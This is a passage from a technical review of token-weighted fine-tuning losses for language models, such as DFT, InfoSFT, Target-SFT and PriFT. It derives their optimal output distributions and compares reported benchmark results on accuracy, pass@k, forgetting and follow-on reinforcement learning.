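Whether confidence weights beat ordinary cross-entropy depends most on sampling temperature. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scores 43.8% on MATH500 with SFT and 64.9% with DFT, sampling at temperature 1.0. *InfoSFT* uses the same model, dataset, number of examples and learning rate but decodes greedily, and reports 61.6% for SFT and 59.2% for DFT. DFT's output is almost deterministic, so random sampling does little harm to its accuracy, while SFT leaves more probability on poor tokens that sampling can pick. For this model,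 the test procedure seems to explain all of DFT's advantage on MATH500.

The decoding method can't explain all of the difference between the two experiments. With greedy decoding, DFT still led SFT by 12 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it trailed SFT by 8.5 points on Llama 3.1-8B. Its score on Llama was 15.5%, well below the 27.4% it reached with random sampling in the original experiment. Less randomness should not hurt DFT that much, so something else must differ between the two set-ups. One known difference is the learning rate, which was twice as high in the original.

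Sampling temperature also complicates the evidence for the model-capability continuum. Li and colleagues used temperature 1.0 in mathematics and 0 in medicine and on the puzzles, so the tests favoured −*p* at the end of the continuum where it won. This may explain part of the contrast between mathematics and medicine, but the gap on the puzzles, 35% against 0%, is too large to explain this way.

The evidence on learning rates favors DFT more clearly. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports that DFT beat SFT with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at all four rates tested, from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, though both losses did noticeably worse at the lowest and highest rates. It also found that batch sizes from 32 to 256 made little difference. Li and colleagues saw no notable change over a wider range of learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is hard to reconcile with the worse results at the lowest and highest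 rates in the other paper. Still, neither search suggests that a badly chosen learning rate caused SFT's low scores in mathematics at temperature 1.0.

Under random sampling, DFT beat SFT on Llama and DeepSeekMath as well as on Qwen. But the largest gains in points came from models pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, and SFT beat DFT on Llama under greedy decoding.

Short training might favour DFT, because it peaks early while SFT has more left to learn, but DFT still led by 9 points in the three-epoch run on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In a similar experiment in *InfoSFT*, SFT did best. After two epochs on 70,000 such examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 52.4% of AMC problems with SFT, 47.5% with InfoSFT and 38.1% with DFT. It had solved 43.7% before fine-tuning. The reasoning format was new to the model, and both confidence-weighted losses gave little weight to the tokens that introduce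 it.

The two experiments used different models and different limits on answer length, 4,096 tokens in the first and about 16,000 in the second. The training examples ran to as many as 8,192 tokens, so a model that had learned to reason at that length might often have been cut off in the first experiment. This would have hurt SFT more if SFT taught the long format better.

One epoch of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave 50.9% on AMC and 20.8% on AIME, against 52.4% and 20.0% for two epochs of SFT. Following SFT with DFT instead gave 33.6% and 12.5%, both below the model's scores before fine-tuning. The first epoch of SFT, which made the new format more likely, was therefore enough for InfoSFT to work roughly as well as more SFT, but DFT still did much worse.

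## What output distribution does a weighted loss aim at?

The models in these benchmarks were trained for one to three epochs. If training instead continued until the loss stopped falling, and the model could set its probabilities after each prefix without affecting those after any other prefix, its probabilities would reach the optimum of the loss. Some token weights change this optimum, while others only change how fast the model approaches it.

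### Fixed weights

Suppose the prefix "The capital of Australia is" occurs many times in the data. Write *d*(*v*) for the share of those occurrences in which token *v* comes next, and *w̄*(*v*) for the mean weight of *v* there. Each occurrence pushes the logits by its weight times (e_v − π). At the optimum the pushes cancel:

$$\sum_v d(v)\,\bar w(v)\,(e_v-\pi)=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*(v)=\frac{d(v)\,\bar w(v)}{\sum_u d(u)\,\bar w(u)}.$$

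The learned probability of a token is therefore proportional to its frequency times its mean weight. If "Sydney" is the next token in 60% of cases with weight 0.5, and "Canberra" in 40% with weight 1, the products are 0.30 and 0.40. The model then gives "Sydney" a probability of about 43% and "Canberra" about 57%, compared with 60% and 40% under ordinary SFT. Lowering the weight of "Sydney" to 0.1 still leaves it at about 13%, and only a weight of 0 removes it.

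Hu and colleagues prove this result for weights that come from a frozen model's probabilities, as in PriFT-prob. They warn that an inaccurate frozen model distorts the optimum. Suppose the correct answer, "Canberra", makes up 60% of the data and "Sydney" 40%, but the frozen model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying the data shares by these weights gives 0.18 and 0.24, so the optimum puts 57% on "Sydney". If the frozen model has seen the answer and gives the two cities 0.95 and 0.02 instead, the optimum puts 99% on "Canberra".

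Their proof also rewrites the loss at one prefix as

$$L = Z \cdot \text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) + \text{constant}, \qquad Z=\sum_u d(u)\,\bar w(u).$$

The ratio between the weights of the tokens that follow a prefix determines the optimal output distribution at that prefix. The total of those weights, *Z*, determines how much the prefix counts relative to others when the model cannot fit them all.

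### A single demonstrated token

Most fine-tuning sets have one answer per prompt, and long answers soon diverge even where prompts repeat, so after most prefixes the data contain only one next token *y*, with *d*(*y*) = 1. The formula then gives π\*(*y*) = 1 for any fixed positive weight, so weights of 0.01 and 100 lead to the same optimum.

Such a weight matters partly because training stops early. Suppose a prefix has two possible continuations, "Sydney" with probability 0.05 and "Canberra" with probability 0.95. Training on "Sydney" in small gradient steps on the logits, with learning rates that add up to 5, raises its probability to 0.84 with weight 1, 0.62 with weight 0.5 and 0.12 with weight 0.1.

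The other reason is that different prompts share the model's parameters. "What is Australia's capital?" and "Name the capital of Australia" are different prompts, but a model that doesn't memorise them separately treats them much like repeats of one prompt. If their demonstrations disagree, the proportional rule applies approximately to the group. A large model trained for many epochs can learn each prompt separately, and the weights then lose some of this influence.

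### The optimum of dynamic fine-tuning

DFT's weights change with the model, so the formula for fixed weights doesn't apply. But DFT has the gradient of −*p*, and averaging over the data shows that it maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_v d(v)\,\pi(v).$$

This objective is linear in the model's probabilities. Moving probability from a less frequent token to a more frequent one always raises it, so the optimum puts all probability on the most frequent token. If the data has "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40%, a model that matches the data scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always answers "Sydney" scores 0.60. Harmless variety is lost in the same way. If 51% of writers put "about" and 49% put "roughly", the optimal model never writes "roughly".

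Hu and colleagues reach the same end point by another route. They hold DFT's weights fixed, solve for the optimum, recompute the weights from the result and repeat. Each round multiplies the model's probabilities by the data frequencies, so after *k* rounds

$$\pi_k(v)\propto \pi_0(v)\,d(v)^k.$$

In the example, each round multiplies the odds of "Sydney" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Starting from 0.05, "Sydney" overtakes "Canberra" in the eighth round and exceeds 99% by the twentieth. Hu and colleagues call these rounds optimisation steps, but a real training step moves the model only slightly instead of solving for the optimum, so the exponential growth comes from their idealised procedure. The linear objective gives the same optimum without assuming that each step is solved exactly.

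The end point depends on the data, not on where the model started, provided that the most frequent token starts with some probability. A short run can end somewhere quite different. If the model starts with "Sydney" at 0.05 and "Canberra" at 0.95, and "Sydney" is the target in 60% of the data, SFT initially closes the gap between the two logits at a rate of 1.1 per unit of learning rate. DFT closes it at 0.019, about 58 times more slowly. A short DFT run would therefore leave the model's confident prediction almost unchanged, although unlimited training would reverse it completely.

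Hu and colleagues also compared fixed and changing weights on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In both versions, the model that computed the weights was shown the final answer. The fixed weights came from the frozen starting model, and the changing weights came from the current model. Average accuracy was 32.9% with fixed weights and 29.8% with changing weights. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 55.7% with fixed weights and 54.9% with changing weights. This favours fixed weights but gives little support to sharpening as the explanation, since sharpening should mainly hurt the second measure, which differed by only 0.8 points.

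They suggest that other weights based on the current model may cause similar sharpening. The formulas give a more mixed picture. For the α family of losses, which runs from SFT at α = 0 to DFT at α = 1, the optimum below α = 1 is

$$\pi^*(v)\propto d(v)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

This is the data distribution sampled at temperature 1 − α, so it sharpens gradually as α increases. The table extends the comparison to other rules. We calculated its figures ourselves by finding where the gradients on two competing tokens balance, with a stop-gradient on the weights.

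| Loss | "Sydney", when it follows in 60% of cases and "Canberra" in 40% | A token that always follows |
|---|---|---|
| Focal weight, γ = 2 | 53% | 100% |
| SFT | 60% | 100% |
| TaiLr, γ = 0.1 | 62% | 100% |
| InfoSFT | 63% | 93% |
| α = 0.5 | 69% | 100% |
| DFT | 100% | 100% |

*InfoSFT* aims for the model to give a token the same probability the expert does, instead of a probability of 1. Its weight therefore falls to zero as the token's probability approaches 0.93, which keeps the model close to the data.

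When α is above 1, the final distribution depends on the model's initial probabilities, even with unlimited training. At α = 2, a model ends on "Canberra" if it initially gives "Sydney" less than 40%, and on "Sydney" if it gives it more. TALR's exponent rises above 1 when the median loss in a batch falls below 1, so late in training it can keep the model on tokens that already have high probability.

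### The target of one update

Xie and colleagues describe weighted losses by the distribution that each update pulls towards, which need not be where training ends. Ordinary cross-entropy towards a target distribution *Q* has the gradient π − *Q* on the logits. For a weight *w* between 0 and 1, choose

$$Q = w\,e_y+(1-w)\,\pi,$$

with a stop-gradient on *Q*. Substituting gives π − *Q* = *w*(π − e_y), exactly the gradient of the weighted loss. A token weight thus says how far to trust the demonstration, and the model's current distribution fills the rest of the target. With "Sydney" at 0.05 and a weight of 0.5, the target for "Sydney" is 0.525.

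That target moves as the model trains. Once the probability of "Sydney" has risen to 0.525, the same weight gives a target of 0.76, and once the probability reaches 0.76, the target is 0.88. The two are equal only when the probability reaches 1, which is the optimum already derived for a single demonstrated token. Xie and colleagues call *Q* the distribution that the loss drives the model to match, but for a weighted loss *Q* describes only how the loss is pushing the model at its current probabilities.

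One can recover *Q* from any differentiable loss. If *g* is the loss's gradient on the logits, then

$$Q=\pi-g.$$

For SFT, this gives a target of 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the others. For DFT, it gives 2*p* − *p*² for the demonstrated token and (1 − *p*)π_k for each alternative. If the model assigns "Sydney" a probability of 0.05, its target is 0.0975, and if the probability is 0.5, the target is 0.75. When the demonstrated token is unlikely, DFT's target is nearly the model's own distribution, so the model learns almost nothing from that token.

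The components of *Q* always sum to 1, but they can be negative or greater than 1. Doubling the SFT loss gives "Sydney" a target of 1.95, even though doubling leaves the optimum unchanged and, in plain gradient descent, halving the learning rate would cancel its effect. Weights above 1 cause the same problem, and dividing all the weights by the largest one removes it. The values in *Q* are therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen scale of the loss.

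### The target of a penalty

Xie and colleagues extend their framework to losses that push away from a distribution, such as GEM, which discourages the model from concentrating on a few tokens. They don't work out the target of a penalty on a single bad token, so the following calculation is our own. The penalty β log *p* has the gradient β(1 − *p*) on the token's own logit. The inversion gives

$$Q_y=p-\beta(1-p)=(1+\beta)p-\beta, \qquad Q_k=(1+\beta)\,\pi_k \;\text{ for } k\neq y.$$

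The target for the penalised token is negative whenever

$$p<\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

With FIGA's β of 0.5, a bad token's target is negative when the model gives the token a probability below 1/3. A bad token at 0.9 has a target of 0.85, but one at 0.05 has a target of −0.425, which no model can output. FIGA's filter penalises only tokens above about 0.55, so if it uses the current model's probabilities, every target it sets is attainable. The 1/3 boundary shifts with the scale of the loss, and the loss lowers the token's probability on both sides of it, so the boundary isn't a threshold for damage.

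Unlikelihood has a simpler target, which is always attainable. Its gradient on the bad token's logit is *p*, so the target for that token is 0. The target for each alternative is π_k/(1 − *p*), which is the model's own probability for that token, scaled up so that the alternatives sum to 1.

If a token's mean weight after some prefix is negative, training can lower the loss without limit by pushing that token's probability toward zero, so no optimum exists. If the positive weights on the token outweigh the negative ones, the proportional formula still holds.

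### Filling the rest of the target

A weighted loss fills the rest of its target with the model's own predictions, which add no training signal. Using a fixed distribution there instead changes the optimum, even when only one token is demonstrated. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds to DFT a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.05 and "Canberra" 0.95. If the demonstrated answer is always "Sydney", the paper's penalty strength of 0.05 brings the optimal probability of "Sydney" to about 95% instead of 100%. If "Sydney" is the answer in only 60% of the data, the optimum is 77%, whereas DFT alone would go to 100%.

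A less extreme optimum does not guarantee a better model. On medical questions, with LLaMA-2-7B and 10,000 examples, adding a KL anchor raised DFT's accuracy from 29.2% to 42.0% but lowered ordinary SFT's from 33.4% to 31.0%.

The starting model can only hold training back, whereas a teacher can supply something new. In Target-SFT, the method of Xie and colleagues, the target is

$$Q=p\,e_y+(1-p)\,\tilde\pi, \qquad \tilde\pi(v)\propto \pi(v)^{1-\eta}\,\pi_T(v)^{\eta},$$

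where π_T is the teacher's distribution and η sets its influence. At η = 0 this is DFT. At η = 1 the teacher alone fills the remainder. The student's probability *p* for the demonstrated token still determines how much the demonstration counts, so the method relies most on the teacher where the student finds the demonstration unlikely.

Suppose the student assigns probability 0.90 to "Melbourne" and 0.05 to each of the other two cities, while the teacher assigns 0.90 to "Canberra" and 0.05 to each of the other two. With η = 0.5, the targets are as follows.

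| Demonstration and loss | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", SFT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Canberra", DFT | 0.0975 | 0.0475 | 0.855 |
| "Canberra", Target-SFT | 0.475 | 0.100 | 0.425 |
| "Sydney", SFT | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Sydney", DFT | 0.0475 | 0.0975 | 0.855 |
| "Sydney", Target-SFT | 0.425 | 0.150 | 0.425 |

DFT makes the same small update toward the demonstrated answer whether it is right or wrong. Target-SFT strongly raises the probability of "Canberra" even when the demonstrated answer is "Sydney". This correction comes entirely from the teacher, so the loss uses an external quality signal here and would pass on the teacher's mistakes just as readily.

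Xie and colleagues tested this in ten combinations of model and data. One baseline is the loss −*p*, which has the same gradient as DFT. Another is distillation, which in the main experiments used a fixed-ratio mix of the teacher's full distribution and the demonstration. The figures are average accuracies in percent over 16 samples per problem.

| Data and model | SFT | −*p* | Distillation | Target-SFT |
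|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 12.99 | 24.20 | 17.81 | 26.93 |
| NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.72 | 32.94 | 30.83 | 38.05 |
| NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.88 | 37.33 | 25.76 | 39.49 |
| OpenR1, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 18.31 | 31.23 | 24.99 | 31.41 |
| OpenR1, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.71 | 39.00 | 25.32 | 41.24 |
| OpenR1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.55 | 32.20 | 47.36 | 49.50 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.2-3B | 32.99 | 36.47 | 33.90 | 37.69 |
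| Medicine, Llama 3.1-8B | 47.41 | 38.60 | 41.86 | 47.73 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.54 | 37.31 | 38.71 | 39.30 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.36 | 47.42 | 50.18 | 52.72 |

Target-SFT scored highest in every comparison, but two of its leads are too small to be meaningful. On OpenR1 with Qwen3, it led −*p* by 0.18 points, but some published averages differ by about a third of a point from the averages of the individual scores. With Llama 3.1-8B, it led SFT by 0.32 points, and each method scored higher on five of the ten medical tests. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on OpenR1, Target-SFT and distillation used a lower sampling temperature than SFT and −*p*, so Target-SFT can be compared fairly only with distillation.

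Some of Target-SFT's gain over SFT and −*p* may come from training that the models' developers had already done. Most of the teachers were the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and Qwen3-1.7B learned from a larger instruction-tuned Qwen3 model. But distillation used the same teachers, and Target-SFT beat it by 0.6 to 15.9 points, so the way Target-SFT uses the teacher does seem to help.

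Another test on OpenR1 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B replaced the adaptive share 1 − *p* with a constant. The best constant scored 39.10%, compared with 41.24% for the full method. The choice of η can affect the score more. On NuminaMath, the same model scored between 34.30% and 38.05% at the three values of η tested. The lowest score still beat every baseline there, but in several other settings a drop of 3.75 points would have eliminated the method's lead.

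Matching a full distribution can work worse than weighting the demonstrated tokens. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to match every next-token probability of the frozen copy that had seen the answer. Accuracy fell from 21.5% before training to 18.8% with one direction of the KL divergence and 14.9% with the other. It rose to 32.9% when they used the same copy only to weight the demonstrated tokens. They attribute the poor results to the mismatch between demonstrated prefixes and those the model generates, but their weighted loss trains on the same demonstrated prefixes, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

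### Weights as rewards

Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward *r* of answers that the model itself generates. At one position, its policy gradient is

$$\nabla J=\sum_v \pi(v)\,r(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v), \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \sum_v d(v)\,w(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)$$

for the upward direction of a weighted loss. The weight takes the place of the reward, but the tokens come from the data instead of the model. If *w* = π, as in DFT, the two expressions agree when *r*(*v*) = *d*(*v*). Over a whole dataset, then, DFT is reinforcement learning in which a token's reward is how often the demonstrations contain it. This is why it ends on the most frequent token, whether or not that token is true.

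Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. With penalty strength τ, the optimal distribution is proportional to π₀(*v*) exp(*r*(*v*)/τ), a standard result that *InfoSFT* also uses. A fixed-weight loss aims at a distribution proportional to *d*(*v*)*w*(*v*), where *d* is the data distribution. If the starting model generated the data, *d* equals π₀, and weights of exp(*r*/τ) give both methods the same optimum. Doubling a weight then corresponds to raising the reward by τ log 2. A weight of 0 corresponds to a reward of negative infinity, and no reward value can produce a negative weight.

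Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two methods through a lower bound. Suppose that a distribution μ generates whole answers and a filter keeps only the successful ones, with reward *R* = 1. The model's success rate is the average of *R* × π/μ over answers from μ. Since *u* ≥ 1 + log *u* for every positive *u*,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[R\,\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R\,\log\pi\big]+\text{constant}.$$

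Maximising the right-hand side is equivalent to SFT on the filtered answers. The bound is exact when π = μ and loosens as π moves away from μ. If a good answer is four times as likely under π as under μ, its true contribution is 4, but it adds only 1 + log 4, or about 2.4, to the bound.

Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound with an auxiliary distribution *q*. In Zhu and colleagues' formulation, each answer's loss is weighted by *q*/μ, and the bound is tightest when *q* is close to the current model, π. If *q* equals π, the weight is π/μ and the gradient is the policy gradient, provided that μ covers everything the model might write.

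Zhu and colleagues treat DFT as another choice of *q* and state that its bound is strictly tighter than SFT's whenever the model's probability varies between demonstrations. This can't hold in general, because when π = μ, SFT's bound with its constant is exact and no other bound can be tighter. They also observe, more soundly, that DFT increasingly favours the answers it has already made likely, so training depends on a shrinking part of the data.

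*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a token-level version of iw-SFT with the weight π(*y_t*)/π_ref(*y_t*), limited to between 0.2 and 1.8. If the reference is a frozen copy of the starting model, every weight begins at 1. A token whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.08 then gets a weight of 1.6, as does one whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Unlike DFT, this rule doesn't give unfamiliar tokens less weight at the start, but it gives more weight to whatever the model learns first.

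Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% for iw-SFT on AIME 2024, equivalent to 20 of its 30 problems. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports 17.64% for iw-SFT on the same test in its own experiments, so the higher score is little evidence of what the weights alone contribute. Qin and Springenberg also extend iw-SFT to data with quality scores, which add information about quality that the ratio of probabilities does not contain.

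### What fixed data cannot supply

Weights can only rebalance continuations that the data contain. If no demonstration contains "Canberra", its frequency is 0, and multiplying that by a larger weight still gives 0. A teacher can add the missing token, as in Target-SFT, and learning from related text may raise its probability through shared parameters. The lower bound has the same limit as the weights, because it assumes that the process behind the data could have produced any answer the model might give.

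Like FIGA's stored corrections, a fixed dataset also provides no penalty for new mistakes. It provides no reward for correct solutions worded differently from its examples either, which is why *GFT* (2026) describes the reward in SFT as extremely sparse. Penalising or rewarding these new answers requires a person, a program or a reward model that can assess what the current model writes.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) suggest why this can help even when the reward model is trained on the same preference data as an offline method. For some tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. The data may then be enough to learn a good checker, and reinforcement learning needs to search only among models that score well on that simple checker. They found more support for this explanation than for the others they examined.

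Generating new answers has the opposite weakness. *InfoSFT* points out that training on a model's own output needs a reward or a way to verify answers, and that it works less well when the model can't already produce the desired behaviour. If the model never writes "Canberra", a checker has no correct answer to reward, but a single demonstration can provide one.

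## What happens to variety, earlier abilities and later reinforcement learning?

A model that always answers in the same way leaves reinforcement learning little to select from, even if its first attempt is usually right.

### Several attempts at each problem

A common measure of variety is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose two models both have an average accuracy of 36%. The first always solves the same 36% of problems and never the others, so its pass@16 is also 36%. The second has a 36% chance on every attempt at every problem, so its pass@16 is 1 − 0.64¹⁶, or 99.9%.

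Wang and colleagues report both figures for five mathematics test sets, after one epoch on 100,000 NuminaMath problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Pass@16 | Qwen3-8B-Base, average | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 64.1 | 29.9 | 66.4 |
| SFT | 23.5 | 55.5 | 23.2 | 55.0 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 57.4 |
| EAFT | 23.1 | 56.8 | 23.6 | 56.1 |
| TALR | 36.7 | 58.1 | 35.1 | 59.2 |
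| Anchored SFT | 35.9 | 60.9 | 35.0 | 62.3 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7 | 69.6 | 39.2 | 65.6 |

On the Qwen mathematics model, DFT raised average accuracy by 15 points over the starting model and lowered pass@16 by 10 points. Ordinary SFT, which weights all tokens equally, raised accuracy by less than 3 points and lowered pass@16 by almost 9, so most of the loss occurs even with equal weights. The drop was largest on the hardest problems. The starting model solved 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, and after either SFT or DFT it solved 4.

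PriFT-prob, which applies DFT's formula to the probabilities of a frozen copy, scored higher than DFT on pass@16, by 14.8 points on the first model and 6.4 on the second. Much of DFT's drop in pass@16 therefore comes from its weights raising token probabilities, which then raise the weights. Wang and colleagues also recomputed the weights of EAFT and TALR from the frozen copy, and average pass@16 rose for both.

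*InfoSFT* gives pass@8 at a sampling temperature of 0.7, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 77.0 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | 63.4 | 54.4 | 56.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 68.0 | 62.1 | 58.9 | 69.1 |
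| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH500 | 20.5 | 57.4 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, AMC | 6.8 | 31.7 | 15.2 | 35.2 |

Programming provides the clearest example of accuracy rising while variety falls. On HumanEval, DFT raised Llama's greedy accuracy from 38.4% to 41.8% but cut its pass@8 from 66.0% to 54.4%. InfoSFT largely avoided this trade-off, with 44.8% greedy accuracy and a pass@8 of 64.6%.

Entropy measurements fit these results. During training on mathematics, the entropy of DFT's output fell towards zero, while SFT's stayed high and InfoSFT's did not collapse. Wang and colleagues also found near-zero entropy at a large share of DFT's tokens on 64 held-out answers. DFT can also remove variety that a model has just gained. After one epoch of SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a pass@8 of 75.9% on AMC. A further epoch of DFT lowered this to 59.0%, while a further epoch of InfoSFT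 instead gave 76.4%.

### Which tokens lose probability

*On the Generalization of SFT* plots the probabilities that models assign to the tokens of the training set before and after training. SFT mainly raised the lowest probabilities. DFT increased both the number of tokens with very high probabilities and the number with very low ones. DPO and PPO had the same effect, but it was much milder.

The tokens at the bottom were generally punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". The paper compares this to teaching, where pupils concentrate on concepts more than connecting words. A simpler explanation is that these tokens mark places where the writer phrased something differently from the model. DFT never directly lowers the probability of a demonstrated token, but it raises the probability of an unlikely one so weakly that training on other text can outweigh the increase. If the model usually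 opens a proof with "We", the opening token gets a large weight in demonstrations that begin with "We" and a small one in those that begin with "Let", so "Let" can end up less likely than before.

Losing an alternative to "We" does little harm. But Wang and colleagues saw the same split when they trained LLaMA-2-7B with DFT on 10,000 medical questions. They sorted the tokens of 64 held-out answers into five groups by initial rank. The typical probability rose quickly towards 1 in the favoured groups and fell towards 0 in the lowest group. Some of those low-ranked tokens may carry the medical facts the training was supposed to teach.

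### Distance from the starting model

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the new data never mention. *InfoSFT* and *GFT* both build on a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, that greater distance from the starting model goes with more forgetting. The distance is the KL divergence, averaged over many prefixes. At one prefix, with π₀ for the starting model, it can be written as

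$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_0(v)}.$$

In the previous section's training run, the model starts with "Canberra" at 0.95 and "Sydney" at 0.05. Training at weight 1 raises "Sydney" to 0.84 and moves the model a distance of 2.09. At weight 0.1, "Sydney" reaches only 0.12 and the distance is 0.04. Since all contexts share the same parameters, a large move in one context is more likely to disturb others. This would explain why reinforcement learning, which trains on answers that are already likely under the model, tends to cause less forgetting than SFT.

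DFT does not necessarily forget less than SFT, even though it barely trains on unlikely tokens. On the medical questions, its divergence from the starting model rose fast and far above SFT's, while both versions of PriFT stayed close to SFT. Sharpening alone increases divergence. If a model's probabilities for two words go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.46, although its first choice is the same. Divergence is also only correlated with forgetting, and it is zero for a model that learns nothing.

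### A new task against earlier abilities

*InfoSFT* tests the trade-off directly. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 2,700 chemistry questions or 4,000 examples of calling software tools, for one or two epochs at several learning rates. It measures earlier abilities by the average score on HumanEval, MATH500 and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The table gives the score on the new task, with the score for earlier abilities in brackets.

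| Choice of trained model | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, best on the new task | 69.6 (72.1) | 66.5 (71.7) | 70.0 (72.8) |
| Chemistry, best that keeps at least 74.5 on earlier abilities | 65.9 (74.5) | 62.7 (75.3) | 69.0 (75.1) |
| Tools, best on the new task | 69.2 (67.2) | 67.0 (68.0) | 68.0 (70.7) |
| Tools, best that keeps at least 74.5 on earlier abilities | 66.0 (75.2) | 66.0 (76.6) | 67.0 (75.0) |

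In chemistry, InfoSFT scores about three points higher than SFT at the same level of retention. The tool-use results are too close to show which method is better. Those scores mostly differ in steps of about one point, which suggests a test of roughly a hundred items, and InfoSFT scores four points lower at one learning rate than at a smaller one.

After training on chemistry, most of the forgetting appeared in IFEval scores. When the learning rate rose tenfold, from the lowest to the highest two-epoch setting, the score fell from 74.7 to 63.6 with SFT, from 72.8 to 62.3 with DFT and from 73.4 to 64.0 with InfoSFT. The weighting rules did not prevent a loss of around ten points at the highest rate, but they helped at a moderate one. At seven times the lowest rate, DFT and InfoSFT scored 69.1 and 68.4, against 64.3 for SFT.

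EAFT and TALR both aim to limit forgetting, and Diao and colleagues found that masking confident conflicts removed most of the usual damage to general abilities. The results were less encouraging for both methods when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 35,000 Python exercises and tested it on two sets of standard problems and on newer contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench v5 |
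|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 65.6 | 30.5 |
| SFT | 68.3 | 63.2 | 22.4 |
| DFT | 60.4 | 60.9 | 24.3 |
| EAFT | 68.3 | 63.8 | 23.9 |
| TALR | 61.0 | 65.3 | 25.0 |
| Anchored SFT | 70.7 | 64.3 | 28.6 |
| PriFT-mass | 78.7 | 64.8 | 39.9 |

On HumanEval+, EAFT lost as much as SFT, and TALR lost 1.5 times as much. TALR almost fully preserved the score on MBPP+, so its result depends on the test. This experiment measures damage to the skill being trained, so it can't show whether either method protects unrelated abilities. It shows that fine-tuning can still make a capable model considerably worse when confident conflicts or unlikely tokens get less weight.

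### Starting reinforcement learning from a weighted model

Wang and colleagues also used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to continue training models that had been trained with SFT, DFT and PriFT. For each model, they used the same reinforcement-learning settings from every starting point. The first two columns for each model give average accuracy before and after DAPO.

| First stage | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before | After | Pass@16 after | Qwen3-8B-Base, before | After | Pass@16 after |
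|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.8 | 32.2 | 61.6 | 23.2 | 42.7 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 31.4 | 35.2 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 31.4 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 36.7 | 46.2 | 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 32.7 | 39.0 | 67.2 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 67.6 |

DFT's lead over SFT shrinks from 13.6 points to 3.0 on the smaller model, and on the larger model it falls from 13.1 points ahead to 3.0 behind. PriFT-mass still leads SFT in average accuracy, by 6.7 points on the smaller model and 5.0 on the larger, though its pass@16 on the larger model ends below SFT's.

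One explanation is that GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it provides no signal when all of them are right or all are wrong. A group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones 99% of the time if each has a 50% chance of being right, but only 22% of the time if that chance is 97% or 3%. Training with DFT makes the model nearly deterministic, which pushes the chance of success on many prompts towards these extremes.

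Reinforcement learning also sharpens the model's distribution, so part of SFT's gain of 14 to 19 points may come from the same reduction in sampling noise that DFT had already achieved in the first stage.

The experiment has no run that skips fine-tuning, so it can't show that any of these first stages was worthwhile. In *GFT*, GRPO alone did better on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B than SFT followed by GRPO. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites conflicting evidence from the wider literature. In some studies of models that handle images and text, SFT harmed later reinforcement learning, especially when the starting model was already strong. But the survey also cites Limozin and colleagues (2026), who traced some reported improvements over plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning to bugs in training software and found that the plain sequence did best once the bugs were fixed.

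Yu and colleagues conclude that a better score after fine-tuning does not necessarily mean a better starting point for reinforcement learning, and that researchers have mostly evaluated SFT methods by the wrong criterion. Several token-weighting methods are now designed specifically to prepare models for reinforcement learning. One increases the gradients on tokens about which the model is uncertain. Another, PEAR, uses importance weights and takes into account how the answer continues. Stopping SFT early is an option that takes less compute, and two studies in the survey found that early checkpoints were better starting points. Another study recommends choosing the checkpoint by its validation loss or by pass@*k* with a large *k*.

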